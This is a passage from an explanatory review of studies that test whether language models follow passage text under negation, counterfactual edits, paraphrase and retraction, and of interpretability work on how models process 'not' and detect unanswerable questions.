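| People | 91.9 | 81.6 | 88.2 |

UnifiedQA-v2-3B, the best model, had already been trained on 20 other question-answering datasets. Its accuracy is 19 points below people's, and its consistency is 39 points below. The consistency gap is larger partly because a consistent answer requires getting all four versions right. If errors were independent, the model, with 73% accuracy, would do this only 29% of the time, and people would do it 71% of the time.

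In a separate analysis, Ravichander and colleagues took questions that UnifiedQA-v2-3B had answered correctly on the original passage and checked its answers after a scope edit. The model was right 91% of the time when the answer should stay the same, but only 63% of the time when it should change. Among 1,080 pairs in which removing the negation should change the answer, the model gave a different answer in 44%. People had agreed on the right answers, so disputed rewrites can't explain most of these failures. The scores date from 2022, and later evidence on negation comes mainly from other tests.

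### Texts that contradict known facts

Reversing a story about a kitten changes only what happens in the story, but many HotpotQA rewrites make a false claim about a real person, which may conflict with a model's stored knowledge. Some benchmarks test this conflict deliberately. FaithEval (2024), for example, includes passages that contradict common knowledge, as well as passages that lack an answer or contradict each other.

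In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced ConFiQA. They started with facts from Wikidata, a public database, about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages, so that models would probably know them. GPT-4 wrote a short description containing each fact, and the researchers replaced the key name throughout with another of the same type. In one example, the English footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American citizen and the politician Željko Komšić becomes head of state of the United States. The question is who heads the country of which Moore is a citizen. A model faithful to the text would answer Komšić, while one relying on stored knowledge would answer Charles III. Zhang and colleagues later reused ConFiQA's altered texts in PFaithBench.

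The benchmark has 6,000 questions about a single altered fact, 6,000 that require a chain of facts with one alteration, and 6,000 with every fact in the chain altered. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave the altered answer and the percentage that gave the original one:

| | One fact: altered answer | One fact: original answer | All facts in a chain altered: altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
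| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 25.6 | 38.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.3 | 29.0 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 44.3 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 56.7 | 1.6 |

Stronger models followed the text less often, the reverse of the pattern in the CoQA and HotpotQA negation tests, where the large models had higher combined accuracy. GPT-4o had probably learned the facts better than Llama-2-7B and answered from them instead of the passage, since it is unlikely to be five times worse at reading a short passage. There was also some reason to override the passages, because they mix the altered fact with accurate details about the same person.

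A reply counts as following the text only if it gives the altered answer without negating it or mentioning the original one. A reply that Moore was American according to the passage but actually British would not count.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Bi and colleagues tried a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to rely on it. The share of altered answers for single facts rose from 24.0% to 58.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 39.3% to 60.3% for Mistral-7B, but fell from 35.8% to 32.7% for Llama-3-8B. Even with an explicit instruction to use only the text, Llama-3.1-70B scored low on the altered texts in PFaithBench.

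Both kinds of reversal test semantic faithfulness as defined, but failing them has different implications. If a model misses that Mr. Earl is married, it has misread the story or ignored it. If it answers that Bobby Moore was British, it may have read the passage correctly and rejected it. Rejecting a passage is useful when the text is wrong, but harmful when the text is newer and more accurate than the model's training data.

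### Negating the question

Researchers can also leave the text alone and reverse the question. Early work of this kind used no passage. In 2020, Kassner and Schütze asked models such as BERT to fill in blanks in sentences, and found that they often completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with the same word. Their experiment tested negation and stored knowledge together, but not whether a model had used a passage.

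In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) added passages from TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions with web documents. One document describes Jimi Hendrix setting his guitar on fire at the 1967 Monterey Pop festival. Mistral-7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who did this and when asked who did not. Kim and colleagues measured how often a model gives the reference answer to both the ordinary question and its negation. Subtracting this rate from accuracy on the ordinary questions gives the equivalent of combined accuracy.

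Across four models and four question formats, the share of repeated answers ranged from 26% to 68%. It was highest for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. The model answered 95.2% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 31.2% of the negated ones, although picking one of the four options at random would avoid the original answer 75% of the time. In free-form answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated its original answer least often, in 26.1% of cases, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT most often, in 43.0%.

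Larger models and longer reasoning both helped. On multiple-choice questions, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 repeated its answer 37 percentage points less often than the 8-billion one. Training Qwen2.5-7B to reason at length before answering cut its rate of repeated answers on free-form questions from 46.9% to 17.4%. Before this training, when asked which player was not sent off in a football match, the model named Roy Keane, who was sent off. After the training, it started with Keane but corrected for the "not" partway through its reasoning and named another player. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, still repeated its answer in 35.1% of cases. In PFaithBench, however, longer reasoning usually made models more likely to answer without evidence. Reasoning may help a model account for a "not" without making it more likely to abstain.

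More recent models still have this problem. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of ordinary and negated questions, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They looked only at questions that a model had first answered correctly. When these questions were negated, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%; otherwise, the models repeated their original answers. About 95% of the changed answers were of the right kind, such as a different city when the question asked for a city.

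These averages include questions about images and questions that models must answer from memory. The figures for two sets of texts about invented people and places are closer to a test of reading:

| Answers changed, in per cent | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, real facts without a text | 55.3 | 66.3 |
| PhantomWiki, invented families | 39.1 | 67.0 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names throughout | 31.6 | 34.9 |

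A typical PhantomWiki question is who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera, a fictional person. The models repeated their original answers on PhantomWiki about as often as on real facts, or more often, and on SynthWorlds about two thirds of the time. Stored facts therefore can't be the main cause of the repetition. The SynthWorlds result is less certain than the others because it rests on a few hundred pairs at most.

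*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that five open-weight models answered 89% to 97% of ordinary prompts correctly, but only 53% to 64% of negated ones. The paper attributes the drop to attention in late layers overriding components that handle negation correctly. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), Seo, Moon and Lim rewrote datasets for detecting false statements to include negations, and found that models struggled with the rewritten datasets.

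Negated questions are a less clear test than negated texts. "Did she live alone?" has one right answer after the story changes, while "Who did not set fire to his guitar?" has billions of right answers. People rarely ask such questions, and a helpful reader might take the "not" for a typing error and answer "Jimi Hendrix". Kim and colleagues argue against this explanation because models that reason longer do respond to the negation. But those models might just take an odd question more literally.

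Yoon and colleagues found that each model has favourite answers that it often gives to negated questions of a certain type. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, the model repeated its original answer much more often when that answer was also a favourite. This is harder to explain if the models are deliberately correcting typing errors, because whether the answer is a favourite should then make little difference. However, the models also repeated answers more often when they were more confident in them, which fits the typing-error explanation, since a reader who is sure of the answer is more likely to suspect a typing error.

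## Changes that should leave the answer the same

Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly and reverses its answer whenever anything in the text changes. In a negation test, its combined accuracy would be 80%, higher than any of the eight models reached on CoQA. But it would also reverse its answer if someone replaced "kitten" with "young cat". Deletion tests have the same weakness, because a model could pass them by abstaining whenever a text looks slightly odd. Researchers can expose such models with edits that change the wording or the evidence but not the right answer. The model that always reverses its answer would never get both versions right on these edits.

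A paraphrase can change what happens inside a model without making the model unfaithful. Chaturvedi and colleagues compare the statement that an action will save two thirds of a population with the statement that one third will die. Both are true in the same situations, but people are likely to follow the first with plans for carrying out the action and the second with a search for alternatives. A model that predicts text well should pick up this difference. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites that keep the meaning strongly alter the relations among a model's internal vectors, sometimes more than edits that change the meaning. A large internal change is therefore not evidence that a model has registered a new meaning, so the controls have to be based on its answers.

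### Which object has which colour?

Chaturvedi and colleagues generated 130 one-sentence stories from five templates, such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house." Each story describes two objects of different colours and comes with four questions. For this story, the answer is "yes" to "Was the car blue?" and "Was the house red?", and "no" to "Was the car red?" and "Was the house blue?". There are 520 questions in total, half with the answer "yes" and half with the answer "no". A model that only checked whether the words occur in the story would always say "yes" and score 50%. To do better, a model has to use predicate-argument structure, which here means which object has which colour.

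The researchers then reworded every question, so that "Was the car red?" became "Was there a red car?". Condition (2) of their definition requires the same answer to both. For the models fine-tuned on CoQA, the table gives accuracy on each wording, then the share of "no" replies, in per cent. A perfect model would score 100 and answer "no" half the time.

| | Accuracy, "Was the car red?" | Accuracy, "Was there a red car?" | Accuracy, "Was the a red car?" | "No" replies, "Was the car red?" | "No" replies, "Was there a red car?" | "No" replies, "Was the a red car?" |
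|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.0 | 69.4 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 59.8 | 100.0 |
| BERT-large | 95.2 | 77.3 | 98.1 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 51.0 | 70.0 | 50.6 | 99.0 | 78.5 | 99.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| XLNet-base | 50.6 | 50.8 | 59.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| XLNet-large | 75.2 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 36.3 | 68.7 |

On the original questions, the three small models did no better than chance. BERT-base said "no" every time, and XLNet-base nearly always said "yes".

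BERT-large fell from 95.2% to 77.3% when the questions were reworded. It answered "no" to only 27.3% of them, so it can have reached 77.3% only by getting every "yes" question right. Its roughly 118 errors were therefore all "yes" replies about an object of a different colour. It made this error on 45% of the questions whose answer was "no", as one would expect from a model that often just checks whether "red" and "car" both occur.

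XLNet-large's accuracy rose slightly, but its share of "no" replies fell from 74.8% to 36.3%. It must therefore have given different answers to the two questions in at least 38% of the pairs, even though both questions have the same meaning.

The reworded question puts the colour before the object and adds "there". To separate the two changes, Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced "there" with "the". The result, "Was the a red car?", is ungrammatical but keeps the new word order. Most scores returned almost to their original values, and BERT-large reached 98.1%. So "there" had caused most of the change. All six models answered "no" less often when the question contained it. Perhaps CoQA questions that begin with "Was there" usually have the answer "yes", which would be easy to check.

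The possibility of a second, red car could justify "unknown", but not BERT-large's "yes".

RoBERTa-large did well on both versions, but this is limited evidence that it uses sentence structure. In all five templates, the colour comes directly before its object, so a model could succeed by checking which words are next to each other. "The car in front of the red house was blue" would be a harder test, because "house" is closer to "blue" than "car" is. The models fine-tuned on HotpotQA failed even the simple version. They either answered "no" or did not treat the questions as yes/no questions, probably because nearly all of HotpotQA's yes/no questions follow a single pattern.

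### An extra space and "not necessarily"

The InstructGPT models did much better. text-davinci-002 answered 99.6% of the original questions and 93.8% of the reworded ones correctly. All 34 of its errors were on questions whose answer was "yes", and in many of these cases adding an extra space to the prompt reversed its reply. An extra space has no bearing on the colour of a car, so Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the model was not using the sentence's structure as it should. But they describe this effect only for questions the model had got wrong. It may have been almost undecided between "yes" and "no" on those questions, so its other 1,006 answers may not have been as easy to reverse.

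text-davinci-003 answered all 1,040 questions correctly, and extra spaces did not affect it. However, 26 of the questions asked whether there was a car in the colour that the story gives to the house. The model said "no" to 12 of them and "not necessarily" to the other 14. Chaturvedi and colleagues doubt that a model using sentence structure would vary its reply in this way. The inconsistency is a flaw, since these questions differ only in their colours. But "not necessarily" is arguably the more careful reply, and neither reply confuses the car with the house.

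### When one reason is withdrawn and another remains

Rewording leaves all the evidence in place. A harder control removes one reason for an answer while another still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this with a selection task in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has priority and the scores are 9 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so the model should choose A. The user then withdraws the statement "A has priority" and asks again. The answer is still A, because A has the highest score. If the scores had been 7 for A and 9 for B, withdrawing the statement would have changed the answer to B.

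The user withdraws the same statement in both cases, so the model has to compare the scores to know whether its answer should change. A model that always repeats its first answer, or always switches, gets every case of one kind wrong. According to Park and colleagues, two earlier benchmarks with withdrawn premises lacked this control. ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer changes, and in DeltaLogic the answer after a removal is always "Unknown".

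This test differs slightly from deleting text, because the withdrawn statement and the model's first answer remain visible in the conversation, and the model has to disregard the statement. The test therefore also measures how well a model handles an update. Its advantage is that the researchers know exactly which reasons remain. In an ordinary text, a second cause that they haven't noticed can still support the original answer.

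Park and colleagues tested ten models with public weights, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,000 versions of the selection task and adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, the model tracks where people are from reports of their movements. FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement follows from a set of premises. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the model either answering directly or writing a short explanation first:

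| | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, explained | Should change, direct | Should change, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection task | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the selection task, the models almost always chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same.

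Models varied widely around the 46.7% average. Qwen3-32B kept the right answer in 97.8% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 91.1%, but Qwen3-14B did so in 17.1% and OLMo-3-7B in 0.2%. When the answer should change, OLMo-3-7B was right 98.9% of the time, too often for a random choice between the other two candidates, which would be right half the time. It probably excluded the candidate who had lost priority and picked the higher-scoring of the other two. This mistake gives the wrong answer whenever the answer should stay the same and the right one whenever it should change, so the 93.1% overstates how well the models reconsidered the evidence.

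Some of the written explanations contain this mistake. In one case, candidate S loses priority but still has the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models chose X instead, with the explanation that it had "the highest score at 774". Park and colleagues picked this case because many models failed it, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

Writing an explanation before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same, but the gains again varied by model. Qwen3-14B improved from 17.1% to 97.5%, while Mistral-7B improved only from 5.4% to 9.0%. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 97.5% when the answer should stay the same but fell from 55.8% to 43.2% when it should change. The model seems to have become more inclined to keep its answer rather than better at comparing scores.

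Instructions helped less. Park and colleagues tried them on five of the models. On the selection task, these models had averaged 54.9% when the answer should stay the same. Telling the models to judge by the remaining evidence added 8.6 points, but general advice to be careful and accurate added 7.0, so the specific content of the instruction made little difference. Across all four datasets, the gains were 3.2 and 1.4 points, respectively.

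These results are also evidence against the idea that models err because they take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, as a person might. Two instructions not to assume this, one of which said not to change an answer merely because of a withdrawal, raised scores on the selection task by only 9.4 points. Fine-tuning on such cases helped far more.

The other datasets are less clear tests of whether a model can fall back on a second reason. ProofWriter includes some good examples. In one, Anne is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet, so she is still quiet if the statement that she is blue is withdrawn. In bAbI, however, when the answer should stay the same, the withdrawn report is about another person or an earlier move, so it never supported the answer. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, whenever the answer should change, it should change to "Unknown".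 A model that answered "Unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% on those cases and 0% on the others, and FOLIO's scores of 81.3% and 30.9% are skewed the same way.

### Six kinds of edit on the same system

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, applied both kinds of edit to the same system, an agent that searches for passages, reads them, checks claims, then answers with citations. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B in several ways. Their method, PCCC-RL, replays some of the agent's decisions with a different choice to estimate how much each decision contributed to a correct and fully supported answer. CM-RL is their ordinary baseline, and C3 is an earlier method that also replays decisions.

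They used 300 pairs of original and edited texts for each of six kinds of edit, none of which played a part in training. Eight separately trained copies of each agent answered every pair. The table gives the average success rates in per cent:

| Edit | Right response | CM-RL | C3 | PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 85.6 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Irrelevant text added | Same answer | 91.0 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
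| Evidence deleted | Abstain, or use other evidence | 63.5 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Relation changed | Follow the new text | 58.8 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| Scope changed | Follow the new text | 50.6 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Value changed | Follow the new text | 61.0 | 66.4 | 71.0 |

PCCC-RL scores 11 points higher than CM-RL after deletions. This is unlikely to be because it gives up answers more readily, since it also keeps its answer more often after a paraphrase or an irrelevant addition (the first two rows). The deletion scores alone would leave that possibility open.

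All three agents, like the fine-tuned UnifiedQA model in the CondaQA experiments, did better when the answer should stay the same than when the text required a new response. The average result on Park and colleagues' selection task was the opposite. The results may differ because Park and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that something has been withdrawn, while in the other two studies the model has to detect the change from the text. If so, models may change their answers too readily when told about a change and too rarely when not told. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

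One relation edit changes "Nila Voss founded Meridian Observatory" to "Nila Voss funded Meridian Observatory" and names Tomas Reed as the founder instead. PCCC-RL switched its answer to Reed, while an agent trained with a fourth method, AM-CF, still answered Voss. A deletion example removes the statement that a museum's founder was born in Bellhaven. The AM-CF agent still answered "Bellhaven" and cited a passage that says only who founded the museum. It is unclear where the agent got this answer, since neither remaining passage appears to mention the town.

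Scope edits were the hardest, but some of the failures are debatable. In one text, "None of the six sensors passed calibration" becomes "Not all of the six sensors passed calibration", and the question is whether none passed. PCCC-RL replied that some had passed. Meng and colleagues count this as wrong because the new sentence would also be true if all six had failed. Most readers would probably make the same inference, since someone who knew that all six had failed would normally say so. Chaturvedi and colleagues follow the opposite convention in the coloured-objects test, where they expect "no" to "Was there a red car?" although the story doesn't strictly rule one out. A model can therefore lose points in one test for an everyday inference that the other expects.

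The eight copies of each agent answered the same 300 pairs, so the 2,400 results for each kind of edit are not independent. The margin of error is about ±5 points for a score near 70%, so the half-point difference between C3 and PCCC-RL on scope edits means little. After changes to a relation, scope or value, the agent also has to cite the right passage, so some failures may be citation errors rather than reading errors.

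Each kind of edit also has its own set of texts, so we cannot tell from the study how often an agent both keeps its answer when the text is paraphrased and gives it up when the evidence is deleted, for the same question. If PCCC-RL's rates of 92.2% and 74.8% came from the same questions, it would do both for between 67% and 75% of them. To measure this directly, researchers would have to apply both edits to every text.

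## What happens inside the models

Deleting evidence can shift a model's internal scores without changing its answer, as Lei and Liu found, so several groups have looked at the vectors inside the models.

### How far embeddings move after a deletion

A token's embedding is the vector that represents it. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet receive an extra token, CLS, that doesn't stand for any word. Its embedding after the last layer acts as a summary of the whole input, and the output heads for "yes", "no" and "unknown" use it.

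Chaturvedi and colleagues compared embeddings before and after deletion by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of vector a. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), a·b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.

They did this after original training and again after intervention-based training, which adds texts without the rationale and teaches the model to answer "unknown" when given such a text. The table shows the average similarity between the full text and the text without the rationale, with arrows going from original to intervention-based training. "Words" are the tokens that occur in both texts.

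| | CoQA, summary token | CoQA, words | HotpotQA, summary token | HotpotQA, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.97 → 0.33 | 0.94 → 0.66 | 0.86 → −0.03 | 0.85 → 0.64 |
| BERT-large | 0.98 → 0.42 | 0.94 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.17 | 0.75 → 0.55 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.92 → 0.55 | 0.95 → 0.75 | 0.91 → 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.59 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.88 → 0.47 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.40 | 0.79 → 0.54 |
| XLNet-base | 0.95 → 0.27 | 0.90 → 0.57 | 0.96 → 0.00 | 0.92 → 0.87 |
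| XLNet-large | 0.89 → 0.53 | 0.86 → 0.52 | 0.81 → −0.01 | 0.91 → 0.77 |

When the CoQA stories are cut off after the rationale, so that the rationale remains, every average is 0.94 or higher under both kinds of training. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that intervention-based training makes the embeddings depend more on the rationale.

A simpler explanation for the summary token is that its drop in similarity may be little more than the "unknown" reply, measured one step before the output. To switch from an answer to "unknown", a model has to change an input to the "unknown" head, and the summary embedding is the obvious candidate. The results after original training fit this explanation. On CoQA, the two BERT models have the highest similarities (0.97 and 0.98) and abstained on only 2% and 4% of the questions after deletion, while RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large have the lowest (0.88 and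 0.89) and abstained on 22% and 32%.

The objection also applies to ordinary words, though less strongly. The "unknown" heads of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet also use the word embeddings, and XLNet's gives more weight to tokens where the answer is likely to start. But a model can abstain without a large change in these embeddings. After intervention-based training on HotpotQA, XLNet-base abstained on 99% of the texts without a rationale, although the similarity of its word embeddings was still 0.87. On CoQA, the similarity for the same model fell to 0.57, a larger change than abstaining seems to require.

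So the word embeddings are the better evidence that the trained models spread information about the deletion through the rest of the text. But this information could be very crude. Every word might receive the same signal that something is missing, without "Cotton" or "barn" being tied to what the deleted sentence said. Subtracting the average change from each word and comparing what remains would help test this, as would deleting an irrelevant sentence, the control suggested earlier for abstentions. The shortened texts also often ended in a loose answer fragment, which may have caused part of the change.

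A model with high similarity after original training may still have used the rationale. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but an output head that uses only the second number would treat them as opposites. A large change may also have little effect on abstention. BERT-large's summary embedding on HotpotQA had a similarity of only 0.53 after original training, but the model abstained on 5.6% of the questions.

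### How models process "not"

Researchers have traced negation in more detail by disabling parts of a model as well as comparing its vectors. *How Language Models Process Negation* reports experiments on six models with about 7 billion parameters each and no instruction tuning. The researchers used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for which the expected continuations are "frog" and "dog". The prompts don't include a passage, so the models have to combine the negation with stored knowledge.

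A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog", so it is positive when "dog" has the higher score. Accuracy on the negated prompts is the share with a positive difference. The researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the difference is larger with "not" than with "indeed".

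Suppose "frog" scores 12 and "dog" 8 after "indeed", but 11 and 10 after "not". The "dog" score minus the "frog" score rises from −4 to −1, so "frog" falls from about 55 times as likely as "dog" to about 2.7 times. The model still wrongly answers "frog" after "not", but the pair counts towards its sensitivity.

| Per cent | Accuracy, "indeed" | Accuracy, "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy, "not", late attention disabled |
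|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The accuracy of 53% to 64% on negated prompts mentioned earlier comes from a second evaluation, which averages the scores of several possible answers.

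Sensitivity of 95% to 98% means that the models respond to the negation even when they answer wrongly. This measure is lenient, though, because it counts any shift in the right direction, however small. Replacing "indeed" with "not" also removes a word that may itself favour "frog".

To find out what keeps the shift from changing the answer, the researchers restricted attention in the later layers so that the last token of the prompt could draw only on itself and the first token, a start marker without meaning. These two tokens normally receive 64% to 80% of the last token's attention, so the change is fairly mild. It raised accuracy on the negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points. Attention in these layers had apparently been promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not".

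The researchers report the best result over all possible starting layers, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts. The best starting layer was past the middle of the network in all six models. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, compared with half for random guessing between the two answers, so late attention is only part of the problem.

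### Building "not Y" and suppressing Y

A model could arrive at "dog" in two ways. It could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours mammals and other animals, or start from animals in general and suppress amphibians. The researchers found signs of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4 of Llama's 32, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the phrase was negated. Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses the next word. Disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling it around layer 17 improved it.

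The researchers then translated the output of the middle attention layers into scores for words. When the prompt contained "not gas", this output promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promoted "America". A language model checked the ten most promoted words in each of several layers and found at least one related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase, in over 80% of the examples. In over 30%, it found words related to Y among the most suppressed, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Later layers turn the meaning into specific answers, such as "solid" into "metal" and "silver".

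The researchers conclude that construction plays the larger part. Disabling layers gives good evidence of where the models process the negation, but the word counts are weaker evidence of how they process it. With ten words from each of several layers, some are likely to look relevant by chance. Repeating the counts on prompts without "not" would show how often this happens.

These findings may help explain why models repeat their answer when a question is negated. They explain less about the negation interventions on CoQA, few of which simply added or removed a "not". The experiments also covered only explicit markers such as "not" and "cannot", and used models that differ in design from BERT.

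### Do models register that a question is unanswerable?

A model that answers without evidence may or may not encode internally that the evidence is missing. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this with probes in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's vectors, without changing the model. They trained each probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last-layer vector of the first token the model generated.

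They tested three instruction-tuned models of 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (real search queries) and MuSiQue (questions that need several paragraphs). For the last two datasets, they made questions unanswerable by replacing the relevant paragraph with a similar one. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models. F1 here measures how well a model identifies unanswerable questions, and an abstention counts as identifying one. The last row is calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

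| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, plain prompt | 37.3–46.3 | 5.7–21.8 | 6.8–17.1 |
| Model's replies, prompt allows abstention | 85.4–92.3 | 83.9–85.6 | 54.1–74.7 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 82.8–90.4 | 85.5–87.3 | 75.5–78.3 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The probes' high scores on Natural Questions only slightly beat what labeling every question unanswerable would score, because 69% of the test questions are. The results on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are more convincing. On MuSiQue, the 11-billion-parameter model abstained on only about 4% of the unanswerable questions, but its probe reached an F1 of 77.5. The vectors for many of the unanswerable questions it answered must therefore have differed from those for answerable questions.

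In most cases, the models' own replies scored close to the probes or above them once the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. This supports the suspicion that InstructGPT's results in the deletion experiments partly reflect a prompt that did not present declining to answer as an option. Mentioning unanswerability also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

A probe can succeed by detecting differences in wording unrelated to answerability. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. In their version of MuSiQue, every question appears once with paragraphs sufficient to answer it and once with a key paragraph replaced by a similar one. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score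 than a randomly chosen answerable one. A classifier based only on word frequencies scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, scored 0.77 to 0.90, so dataset-specific wording is unlikely to explain their performance.

Similar signs appear while models reason. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, probes could in most cases tell solvable from unsolvable mathematics problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning, yet the five models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable ones. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained it correctly. These explanations are weaker evidence of awareness, because the question reveals that the problem has no answer.

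### Why the signal does not always lead to abstention

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for where the signal is lost. They examined ten models on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and a set of questions with no definite answer. For each question, they calculated a margin by subtracting the highest logit of any token that begins an abstention from the highest logit of any other token. The sign of this margin, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases.

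The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. As with "not", the output scores generally shift in the right direction, but sometimes not by enough to change the reply.

Nguyen and colleagues then identified the parts of each model that most affect the margin, typically about 5% of its attention heads and feed-forward layers (the layers that process each token separately). Parts that favour answering tend to act before those that favour abstaining. The researchers describe the later parts as a correction that is often too weak.

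Strengthening the correction does not solve the problem. Amplifying the parts that favour abstention up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the main effect was that the models abstained more often overall. A small classifier given the contribution of each part separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the margin, and cut abstentions on answerable questions to 12.7%. The separate contributions therefore contain information that is lost when the model adds them together.

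An average over all questions doesn't show that a model detected the gap in each question it wrongly answered. The 27% may include many questions where the signal was weak or absent. Slobodkin and colleagues' MuSiQue result is less open to this doubt, because the models answered nearly all of that dataset's unanswerable questions. To settle the matter, researchers should report how well a probe does on wrongly answered questions alone.

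### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses what the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, points out that a probe may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the property of interest, and that later layers may never use the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse in image models that count objects, where some middle-layer vectors influenced the count although a probe could barely read it from them. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from vectors that had no influence on the output.

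Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing that information inside the model. Slobodkin and colleagues did this by removing the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions that a linear probe could detect in one model's last layer. On SQuAD 2.0, the model's F1 for identifying unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the removal did some general damage. The larger drop on unanswerable questions suggests that the model had been using at least part of the information the probe detected.

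Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, subtracted the average vector for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, then added the difference to the internal states of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the vector instead lowered these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%.

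The vector clearly controls abstention, but it may not represent missing evidence. Lavi and colleagues tried vectors from many positions in each model and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable". The vector could therefore encode a tendency to say that word, which the model normally activates after detecting by other means that evidence is missing. However, the vector also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in datasets it was not derived from, so it has some connection to answerability.

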